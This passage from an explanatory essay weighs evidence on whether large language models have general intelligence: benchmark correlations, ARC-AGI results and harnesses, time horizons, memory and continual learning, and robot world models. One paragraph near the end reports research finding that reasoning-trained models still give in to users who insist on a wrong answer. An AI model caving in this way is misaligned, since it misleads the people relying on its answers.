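vary as much as possible from model to model. That weighted sum is the first principal component. In this example every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, so the three weights are equal, at about 0.58. The variance of the sum is then 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. Three standardised tests have a total variance of 3, so the component accounts for 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variation. With real data the correlations differ and a computer finds the weights.

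These models have a much stronger general factor than people do, but it comes entirely from D and E, which cost more and are better at every subject. A, B and C had the same budget, and each is best at a different subject. Among those three, every pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5. The table doesn't show that the same part of model E does both mathematics and history.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) is the best-known early search for such a factor in real models. It used the scores of 591 models on 12 tests from a public leaderboard. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac gave several reasons why the factor might be stronger than in people. Models don't get tired, half of the tests had more than 500 questions, and no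 test covered spatial ability, so the tests were more alike than those in a full human battery. For this last reason they declined to call the factor general intelligence.

Later analyses also found a large common factor, though its size varies widely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 tests. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five tests, while Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a wider set of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in the models researchers include and to overly narrow sets of tests.

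Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 tests, hid some of the scores and tried to predict them. Their predictions were best when they described each model with two numbers. One number tracked overall capability, and the other separated kinds of task, with long documents and some coding tests at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Scores on five tests predicted the rest of a model's published results with a median error of 3.9 points. Five scores could not predict the rest this well if the tests all measured unrelated skills.

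### What the common factor might be

A general factor doesn't show that the models perform well. As Ilić and Gignac note, g appears among people at every level of ability, and the 591 models they studied averaged only 49% on the tests.

The factor may reflect developers' resources rather than an ability. Large hospitals have more surgeons and more parking spaces than small ones because they are larger, not because surgery and parking draw on the same skill. Similarly, a developer with a large budget can afford a bigger network, more text and more practice problems in every subject. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) computes a first principal component from how accurately models predict the next token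 of well-known texts, then uses it to estimate the number of parameters in models whose size companies have not disclosed.

Krakauer tested a related explanation, that later models are better at everything. After he removed the trend over time from each test's scores, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation, so release dates alone don't explain the factor. But companies often release a large model and a cheap small one in the same month, so differences in budget could still explain much of the remaining variation.

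Krakauer also argues that the factor has begun to break up since developers started training models to reason. Its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among the newest, but the second figure comes from only four models. He adds that most of the correlations left after subtracting the factor were negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation underneath. But the subtraction itself mostly explains these negative correlations. If five tests count about equally towards the factor, what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on one test must be below it on others. Pure noise would give an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

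Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its own data, whose second component it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched the company's priorities at the time. Claude's recent proofs show that the weakness in mathematics did not last, but Anthropic could have removed it in either world.

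Correlations can show that one score predicts another, which helps people choose a model. They can't distinguish the route view from the component view, because a system made of several separate parts would produce the same correlations if developers improved all the parts together. Experiments that train a single model on one subject and test it on others, like those on mathematics practice, come closer to an answer because only the training on that subject changes.

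### Tasks that nobody has practised

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough data and practice. A chess program may beat every human player without being able to learn draughts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, someone who plays a decent game of chess after an afternoon's instruction has shown more intelligence than a program that needed millions of games to reach the same level.

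Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill the hole in a blue shape with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help, and the rules rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside.

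The first test stayed difficult for about five years. In 2020 the winner of a public contest solved roughly 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version, models with only pretraining still do badly on the first test, and rapid progress began with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. By March 2026 the best model exceeded 96%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The second version, which requires several steps of reasoning, stayed difficult for less than two years. The winning score in ARC Prize's contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

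High scores on the first two versions of ARC may partly reflect practice. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC mapping between numbers and colours, even though the question didn't include it. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The model then needs to adapt much less to the hidden puzzles, even if it has never seen any of them.

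ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, makes such preparation harder. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has several levels that build on one another. The hidden games differ deliberately from the public ones. The score for a level depends on how many moves the system needs:

score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of moves a fairly efficient human player took and a is the number the system took, with a cap on the reward for beating the human. A system that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Trying everything until something works therefore earns almost nothing.

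At the test's launch in March 2026, the leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. People, according to the paper, "can solve 100% of the environments". Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two finished it, so an average person would not necessarily solve them all.

### Why one model has two scores

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a harness (the software around a model) adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The original GPT-6 Astra had shown an even larger gap in September, which led the technology journalist Constantin (2026) to headline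 her report *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

Some harnesses deserve that criticism. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers, who built harnesses after seeing three of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game, so the success was narrow.

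The adapted software for Astra keeps the model's earlier reasoning and shortens the record when it gets too long, but it supplies no strategy. OpenAI had already argued for these two settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

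With the standard software, the model keeps only the notes it has written from one move to the next. The people ARC Prize tested could rely on memory but had no notepad, so neither set-up quite matches the conditions they had. The higher score is the better measure of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, but the lower one shows a real weakness, because an agent on a job that lasts for weeks also has to work from its notes and judge in advance what it will need.

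ARC Prize had expected that even a system able to finish the games would need many more moves than people. With the adapted software, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on each game in a shorthand it had made up, recording coordinates, rules and planned moves. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The shorthand supports his view that symbols are useful, but a language model invented it without needing a separate symbolic system.

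Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's September post on these results before it appeared. The post calls the results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software. It also notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

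Novelty tests come closer than correlations to measuring what people mean by general intelligence, but they cover little of what people do. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that models with higher scores on earlier ARC tests were not reliably the ones users preferred on LMArena, a site where people vote between two answers. Users may prefer a friendly answer to a clever one, but someone choosing a model to answer customers' emails would still learn little from its score on ARC's coloured-grid puzzles.

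### Long tasks and broad profiles

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It first times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how steeply success falls, and H is the model's time horizon. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 90% of tasks that take a person three hours. The horizon has nothing to do with how long the model itself takes.

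In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving on tasks that are difficult to score.

Testing models on long tasks addresses one of the complaints in Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review. She objects that companies test AI on isolated tasks, while most jobs require people to understand how tasks relate and adapt when something changes. A project that takes a skilled person three days contains many connected tasks, and a model can't finish it without noticing and fixing some of its own mistakes.

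But a long time horizon does not show that an ability is general. A payroll program does in seconds what would take a clerk weeks, so it would have a very long time horizon on payroll and none on anything else. METR's tasks are more varied than that, but they are largely about software. The forum post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the time horizon as more focused on coding than Epoch AI's general index. A rising horizon therefore shows that models can sustain work on a problem, but other tests are needed to show how many kinds of problem this applies to.

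Ability profiles measure breadth directly. Hendrycks and colleagues base the ten categories in their definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of correlations between tests. A profile can reveal a gap that a single total would hide. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage. A system could score 90% overall while completely lacking one ability that nearly every job requires.

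It is also unclear whether human categories suit machines. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to fall into four groups from the same theory, covering reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, and reading and writing, but a model built on this assumption didn't fit the data. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. This is understandable, since an LLM gets most of its knowledge by reading. The categories are still a reasonable checklist of what people can do, but a gap in the profile doesn't necessarily mean that a part of the machine is missing.

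### Uneven abilities

Mitchell doubts that we can predict much about what a model will do next from scores of any kind. She uses the term "jagged intelligence" for excellent performance on some problems and surprising failures on others that look similar. She writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

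Mitchell's point and the finding that correlations between tests are stronger among models than among people can both be true. The correlations mean that a model that beats another at mathematics will probably beat it at law too. Mitchell's point is about a single model, which may solve a problem and then fail when someone rewords it. A score averaged over hundreds of questions hides such failures, and two models can have the same average while failing on entirely different questions.

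Mitchell therefore wants researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which, like language models, can't explain how they reached an answer. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. An investigator discovered that the horse was picking up unconscious cues from his questioners by having people ask questions they didn't know the answers to. Similarly, a good test of a model changes whatever the model might be relying on instead of the intended skill.

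Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, traces the unevenness to the way developers improve models. He writes in *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General* that pretraining on the public web gave models broad knowledge, but progress after that became piecemeal. To make a model good at a particular programming language or branch of finance, researchers find or generate a lot of relevant data, clean it and train the model on it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise. A person can do a wider range of things with far less text and practice.

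The ARC Prize Foundation's paper takes a similar view and calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. It argues that models reason well where they have enough knowledge of a subject and developers can check the answers exactly, whereas people's ability to reason does not depend on knowledge of the subject. The claim about people is too strong, because a brilliant lawyer may reason badly about medicine, and doctors spend years acquiring the knowledge they reason with.

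Ng's account would make the contingent world more plausible, but he still expects piecemeal work and the limited generalisation that models do show to keep producing rapid improvement. If so, LLMs could eventually do most of what people do without learning as efficiently as people. They would then meet a definition of AGI based on what a system can do, but not Chollet's.

### Which failures would show that a system is narrow

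Defenders of LLMs reply that people are uneven too. The average correlation between mental tests, 0.45 to 0.50, is low enough that someone can be good with words and bad with maps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that only about 75% of participants solved a typical task on ARC-AGI-2, even though its designers had checked that people could solve it. People also look uneven next to a machine that can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly, since they can't do that but can recognise a friend from behind.

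People can also fail when only the wording changes. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and have to say which ones they need to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. When other researchers had the cards represent drinkers and changed the rule to a minimum drinking age, most people got it right, although the logic was the same.

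Uneven abilities alone don't make a system narrow. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, which makes it difficult to place people and models on a single scale. A model may fail at something easy for people just because different things are hard for it.

Dhar and colleagues suggest judging generality by how a model's success declines as tasks get harder. A general system should succeed on nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and then fail, while a specialised one succeeds and fails across the whole range. They measure the spread of a model's successes and treat a smaller spread as a sign of more generality. But this makes a model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 less general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 5, because its successes cover a wider range. The measure therefore makes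 sense only for models of about the same overall ability.

A better sign of narrowness is that a model's failures depend on what it has practised rather than on how hard the task is. Suppose a model can organise a wedding but not a funeral of the same size, and its developers then train it on funerals. If it also gets better at conferences and house moves, the training has improved something general. If it improves only at funerals, and each new kind of event needs its own training, the model has a collection of separate skills, even if it has many of them. A person who can organise weddings usually needs only a little experience to organise funerals, because most of what they learned carries over.

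ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence for both sides. When it launched, models that led on almost every other test scored under 1%, which suggests that those tests had overstated how well the models could handle something new. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which by OpenAI's account had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, tripled its score once the software let it keep its reasoning. The same change took Astra close to 100% across dozens of games. If the models had only a collection of separate skills, each game should have needed a different fix. Since one change worked across so many games, the failures probably had a common cause other than an inability to work out new rules.

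This argument holds only if Astra had not practised on many similar games. ARC Prize keeps its test games hidden, but outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't rule out that it practised on many similar ones.

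## Abilities that are still missing, and whether they can be added

Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, but playing doesn't change its network, so nothing it learned remains once the session ends and its record is gone. Both sides accept that current systems have gaps like this one. Those who hold the route view expect to fill them by training LLMs further and adding parts to them, while those who hold the component view expect to need a different kind of system. They argue most about lasting learning after release, learning from few examples, and physical action.

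### Learning that lasts

Because a released LLM's weights normally stay fixed, it can take in new information only through its context, the text it is currently processing. Context is limited because a standard Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so twice as much text takes about four times as many comparisons. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token context in 20 hours, about halfway through a new employee's first week.

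Companies could let a model's weights keep changing during use, but the same weights serve millions of customers, so what the model learned from one customer might leak to another. The company would also have to keep retesting the model. Instead, developers look at how people use a model and adjust its training accordingly. The roboticist Sergey Levine told Patel in 2025 that this was already a feedback loop that relied on people, and that an automatic version was very close to working.

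The usual addition is a memory outside the network. The agent writes notes to a file, or separate software stores short memories and retrieves the relevant ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such methods help. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

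Their measure of learning is

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀),

where r₁ is a system's average score when it can use its earlier experience, r₀ is its score when it starts afresh on every question, and r_max is the best possible score. A system that scores 40 out of 100 afresh and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. Averaged over the six tasks, the results include:

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain |
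|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Keeps its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| Keeps the whole record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Stores and retrieves short memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Updates a "playbook" after each question (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
| Keeps its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

Mem0 did as well on this measure as keeping everything, so Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping everything beats dedicated memory systems is a little too strong. Keeping everything also works best on short jobs, and these tasks had only tens of questions each. Still, the notes clearly lost useful information. Systems also tended to repeat early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. More capable models did not always learn better, as Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet.

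*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests longer professional jobs, again with fixed weights. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in the same role. In one task, an agent helps a team that uses an old processor design. It lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chips, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice for customers who have already bought chips. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures.

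The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the 600 assignments, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. That figure understates its performance because it counts assignments the system never reached. It finished 28 tasks and failed one assignment in each of the other 92, so it passed 286 of the 378 assignments it reached, or 76%. Each assignment has about 27 criteria, and missing one means failing. Someone who met each criterion 99% of the time would also pass only 76% of assignments at the first attempt, if mistakes were independent. Memory files can evidently support fairly long jobs. But unlike the gain measure, a completion rate doesn't separate what the system learned during the task from what the model could already do.

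Notes are also a poor way to keep a skill. A nurse who has put in hundreds of drips does it faster and better without consulting anything, but an agent has to reread its notes each time, and they take up the context they were meant to save.

The more ambitious addition is to keep training the weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages older abilities. This happens because many abilities share the same weights, so an adjustment that lowers the loss on new material may raise it on older material. Researchers demonstrated the problem in 1989. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to write each new text into its own weights and to choose which layers to change. The reward has separate terms for what the model learns and what it forgets.

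Other researchers have modeled their methods on sleep. The model first learns from material in its context. Training during a "sleep" phase then teaches it to respond the same way without that material, which moves the knowledge into the weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) tests this by having models learn unfamiliar languages one after another, since LLMs often overwrite the first language with the second. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) describes released models as largely static and also proposes a sleep phase.

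If this works over months in a real job, it will support the route view, because the system will still be an LLM with an extra stage of training. Learning two languages in a row is a much easier test. David Silver's company intends to build the proposed replacement, a system that learns from its own experience from the start. According to Transformer, the company has no product and probably won't for quite some time, so memory files and sleep phases can't yet be compared with a working alternative.

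### Learning from few examples

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He also described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most of us would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, only more so.

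How much more practice they get can be estimated from language alone. A fifteen-year-old's total, using the assumptions about young children's hearing from the study of children's naturalistic experiences, looks like this:

| Source | Calculation | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | 697 utterances an hour × 10 words × 4,000 hours a year × 15 years | 418 million |
| Read | 200 words a minute × 1 hour a day × 8 years | 35 million |
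| Total | | 453 million |

At about four tokens to three words, that is 600 million tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has taken in 33,000 times as much. The teenager, at 40 million tokens a year, would need half a million years to take in that much.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the model also learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, chemistry and medicine. Sutskever grants that the teenager knows far less, but says that teenagers understand what they do know more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make. A fairer test is to train models on about as many words as a child encounters. Researchers do this in the BabyLM contest, which limits training text to 100 million words or fewer. The better entries learn a lot of grammar, but are still far less capable than a teenager.

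One reply is that a newborn is not an untrained network. Patel suggested that pretraining might correspond to evolution, or to the years of childhood before a person does useful work. Sutskever said that pretraining is meant to serve as both but differs from each. Evolution can't have given us anything like the contents of a training set, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each), while 20 trillion tokens of text take up some 60 terabytes. But evolution could have supplied a small amount of very useful information, such as a good way of learning and a sense of what to pay attention to.

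Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He rejects it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those quickly too, he infers that they have a better method of learning. The inference isn't secure, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as judging quantities and finding one's way around. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world.

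A second reply is that LLMs do learn from few examples once pretraining is over. Chang showed models two sums in which the minus sign means "add", 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, and then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model he tested answered 11 instead of 5. He compares this to a four-year-old who learns to recognise cats from three or four labelled photos, after four years of looking at things. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is a more demanding example. So the remark from 2025 now seems too sweeping. Models can learn quickly in context, but they lose what they learned when the session ends, and changing their weights still takes a huge amount of data.

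Sutskever discussed one possible addition, a value function, which estimates during a task how well it is going. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can tell they are driving badly without an examiner. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks anything they can do can also be done without them, only more slowly.

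For the deeper problem, he has a different idea, a principle of machine learning that he declined to describe. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion. Humans learn more efficiently than LLMs, which proves that such learning is possible but not that it requires abandoning LLMs. Because he hasn't disclosed the principle, it can't count as evidence for either view.

### Robots and teenage drivers

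Yann LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a matter of hours, while no robot can yet be trusted with a ten-year-old's household chores. Sutskever remembered LeCun's figure for learning to drive as ten hours. Transformer's overview reports that its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation.

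Many of Waymo's miles were taxi rides rather than training, and the teenager already knew useful things before starting to practise. Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. As Levine said to Patel, a sixteen-year-old has had years to learn about the world, and nobody would let a five-year-old drive. Ten hours of driving practice is therefore more like the last stage of a model's training than all of it. LeCun can accept this and still ask what the earlier stages should consist of, since teenagers don't prepare for driving by reading internet text.

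Some robotics researchers take a language model already trained on web text and images and train it further on recordings of robots, so that it outputs movements as well as words. In Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), each movement is a short string of tokens. RT-2 succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1, which had learned mainly from robot recordings. RT-2 was also a much larger network, but size doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a large version trained from scratch on robot data did very badly. Training on web text and images evidently helped RT-2 control a robot arm.

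Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, has robots that fold laundry and try to clean kitchens in homes they have never entered. His team found that once a model was good enough, they could improve it further just by standing next to the robot and telling it what to do, such as picking up the cup and putting it in the sink. Language also supplies common sense. A language model can predict what is likely to happen to someone who ignores a "slippery floor" sign, so a robot doesn't have to learn this by falling. In late 2025 the company reported that letting its robots practise had roughly halved their failures on some of the hardest tasks.

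Vincent Sitzmann of MIT thinks LLMs are the wrong starting point for systems that act. He told Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, that early attempts to make LLMs act "kind of worked, but not really", because video and movement are continuous while text comes in separate tokens. His group's Large Video Planner generates a video of a hand picking up a mug from a picture of a desk. Software then tracks the hand and has a robot copy its movements. Sitzmann acknowledges that pixels don't control a robot by themselves, and that turning them into good decisions is still a research problem. Video models also lose track of things that are out of view. In one simulated version of Minecraft, a player could turn away from a mountain and find it gone when they turned back.

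Moo Jin Kim and colleagues have built robot controllers of both kinds. OpenVLA-OFT (2025) starts from a language model with vision, and Cosmos Policy (2026) from Nvidia's video generator. Both took LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks:

| System | Starting point | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Language model with vision | Real robot, unfamiliar situations | 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Language model with vision | LIBERO | 97.1% |
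| Cosmos Policy | Video model | LIBERO | 98.5% |
| Cosmos Policy | Video model | RoboCasa, simulated kitchens | 67.1% |

Only the two LIBERO results are directly comparable, and they are nearly equal. Scores on LIBERO are also close to the maximum, and both systems had seen demonstrations of its tasks. When a robot has plenty of demonstrations, it seems to make little difference whether its network first learned from text or from video. LIBERO doesn't test the harder case of a kitchen the robot has never seen, so these scores can't be used to tell which starting point helps more there. In 2025, Levine's median estimate was that a robot able to run a household was five years away.

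### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts only an abstract summary of what comes next. Training can leave unpredictable or unimportant details out of that summary, whereas a video generator has to predict details such as every leaf on a tree.

It has two main parts. An encoder E turns what the camera sees into a vector, and a predictor P takes that vector and an action a and outputs the vector it expects next. If x is the current view and y is the view after the action, training reduces the distance

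D = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖.

If the encoder gives every scene the same vector, the prediction is always right and D is zero, but the system has learned nothing. Much of the research on JEPAs is about preventing this collapse, for example by requiring the vectors for different scenes to stay spread out.

The robot plans by using the predictor to try out actions. Suppose its goal is a picture of a cup on a shelf. It predicts the result of moving its arm left, right or up, and measures how far each predicted vector is from the goal's vector. If the distances are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, it moves right, looks again and repeats. A real system compares many sequences of several movements, and doesn't need to generate a picture or a sentence to do so.

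The best-known demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun still worked there. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a video generator used in the same way. It is impressive that the model needed so little robot data, and this supports LeCun's claim that watching the world is good preparation for acting in it. But researchers had to show the robot pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the goal, which a toddler doesn't need in order to move a cup.

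LeCun has since founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It aims to build world models that can predict the effects of actions both in the physical world and beyond it, for example to work out what a company should do to enter a new market. The public has seen little of this so far. Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI Labs and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even suppliers to such companies sometimes don't know what their work is for.

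Secrecy makes commercial sense and isn't evidence that the research is failing, but it means the case for JEPA still rests mostly on published research, which is mixed. In preprints from May 2026, researchers in LeCun's circle found support for the theory behind the training target but also found that current models are brittle, according to Tech Times.

Not every world-model company shares LeCun's wish to avoid generating images. In September, Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, introduced Atlas, a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes together. *Atlas* (2026) describes a Transformer that generates up to a minute of video, reconstructs real places from photos and improves with more computing power. The model learned from text and visual data together, unlike LLMs that had vision added later or systems that don't use text. If models like it become good at both reasoning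 and controlling robots, each side of the dispute may cite them as evidence for its view.

### A store of patterns and something to direct it

Chang thinks that both the people who want to scale LLMs and the people who want to replace them have misidentified the problem. He compares an LLM to an ocean full of fish. Someone who casts a net without bait catches whatever is most common, and in the same way a vague question gets a generic or invented answer. Adding a world model makes the ocean larger, but his coordination layer is still needed to determine where to fish and which fish to throw back.

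He tries to make the idea precise with a score for how strongly a prompt calls up a pattern,

S = ρ − d − γ log k,

where ρ is how much support the prompt gives the pattern, d is how unstable the pattern is when the wording changes, k is the number of examples, and γ sets the cost of adding more. The model follows whichever pattern has the highest score. In the example with the minus sign, ordinary subtraction starts ahead, and two examples are enough for "add" to overtake it. The formula also implies that too many examples will eventually bring back the old answer, because the cost keeps rising after the support has levelled off. That is a risky prediction, since models often keep improving with hundreds of examples.

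Chang's strongest evidence concerns control. A model with too little control gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer, while a model with too much also rejects sound arguments. He reports that training GPT-5 models to reason more did not stop them from giving in, and that the rate rose to 11.4% for GPT-5.1. His system of debating models therefore includes software that adjusts how hard they challenge one another.

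A layer like this would give an agent a more orderly memory and might stop it from undoing its own repairs. It wouldn't add anything new to the model's weights or enable a robot to grasp a cup. Reasoning training may also make much of the layer unnecessary. The systems that produced the recent mathematical proofs had to notice and repair their own mistakes over very long arguments, although a proof checker helped them. If models learn to check themselves equally well where no such checker exists, that will show that LLMs can learn coordination.

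It is also hard to tell whether an added component is responsible for a result. Yuan Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with symbolic procedures because he thinks that an LLM with fixed weights can't form truly new concepts. An engineer asked its platform for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor each gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which suggested something similar without the symbolic part. They weren't experts and didn't test the designs, but comparing the platform with an LLM alone is the right way to check whether the symbolic part is needed.

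### Where the finished system gets its ability

The same kind of comparison could decide between the route view and the component view. Suppose that in 2032 a robot runs a household well, using a language model, a video model, a memory and a planner. Whether it is an extended LLM depends on how much of its ability comes from pretraining on text, not on which parts it contains.

The obvious test is to build it again without that pretraining and see how much worse it gets. But this can mislead when abilities depend on each other. Take these invented results for four versions of the robot:

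| Trained on text | Trained on video and physical practice | Chores completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% |

The robot's score drops by 50 of its 80 points without text and by 70 without video and practice together, so each source seems to account for most of its ability. A fairer method averages the points each source adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Text adds 10 points when it comes first and 50 when it comes last, an average of 30. Video and practice add 30 and 70, an average of 50. The averages sum to 80, so text gets three-eighths of the credit.

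Training a leading system four times would be extremely expensive, but researchers can do it with smaller ones, as RT-2's developers did when they trained a version from scratch. The answer will probably depend on the task. A theorem prover could do almost nothing without text, because it would have no successes to learn from, but V-JEPA 2 can already move cups after training without text.

For a system that did both, the route view would be right if training on text accounted for most of its ability across the whole range, including handling unexpected problems such as a leaking dishwasher or a guest with a nut allergy. The component view would be right if the robot trained without text could handle the leak just as well after someone pressed a button marked "kitchen", because text would then have taught the system to understand requests but little about carrying them out.

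## What the question does to forecasts

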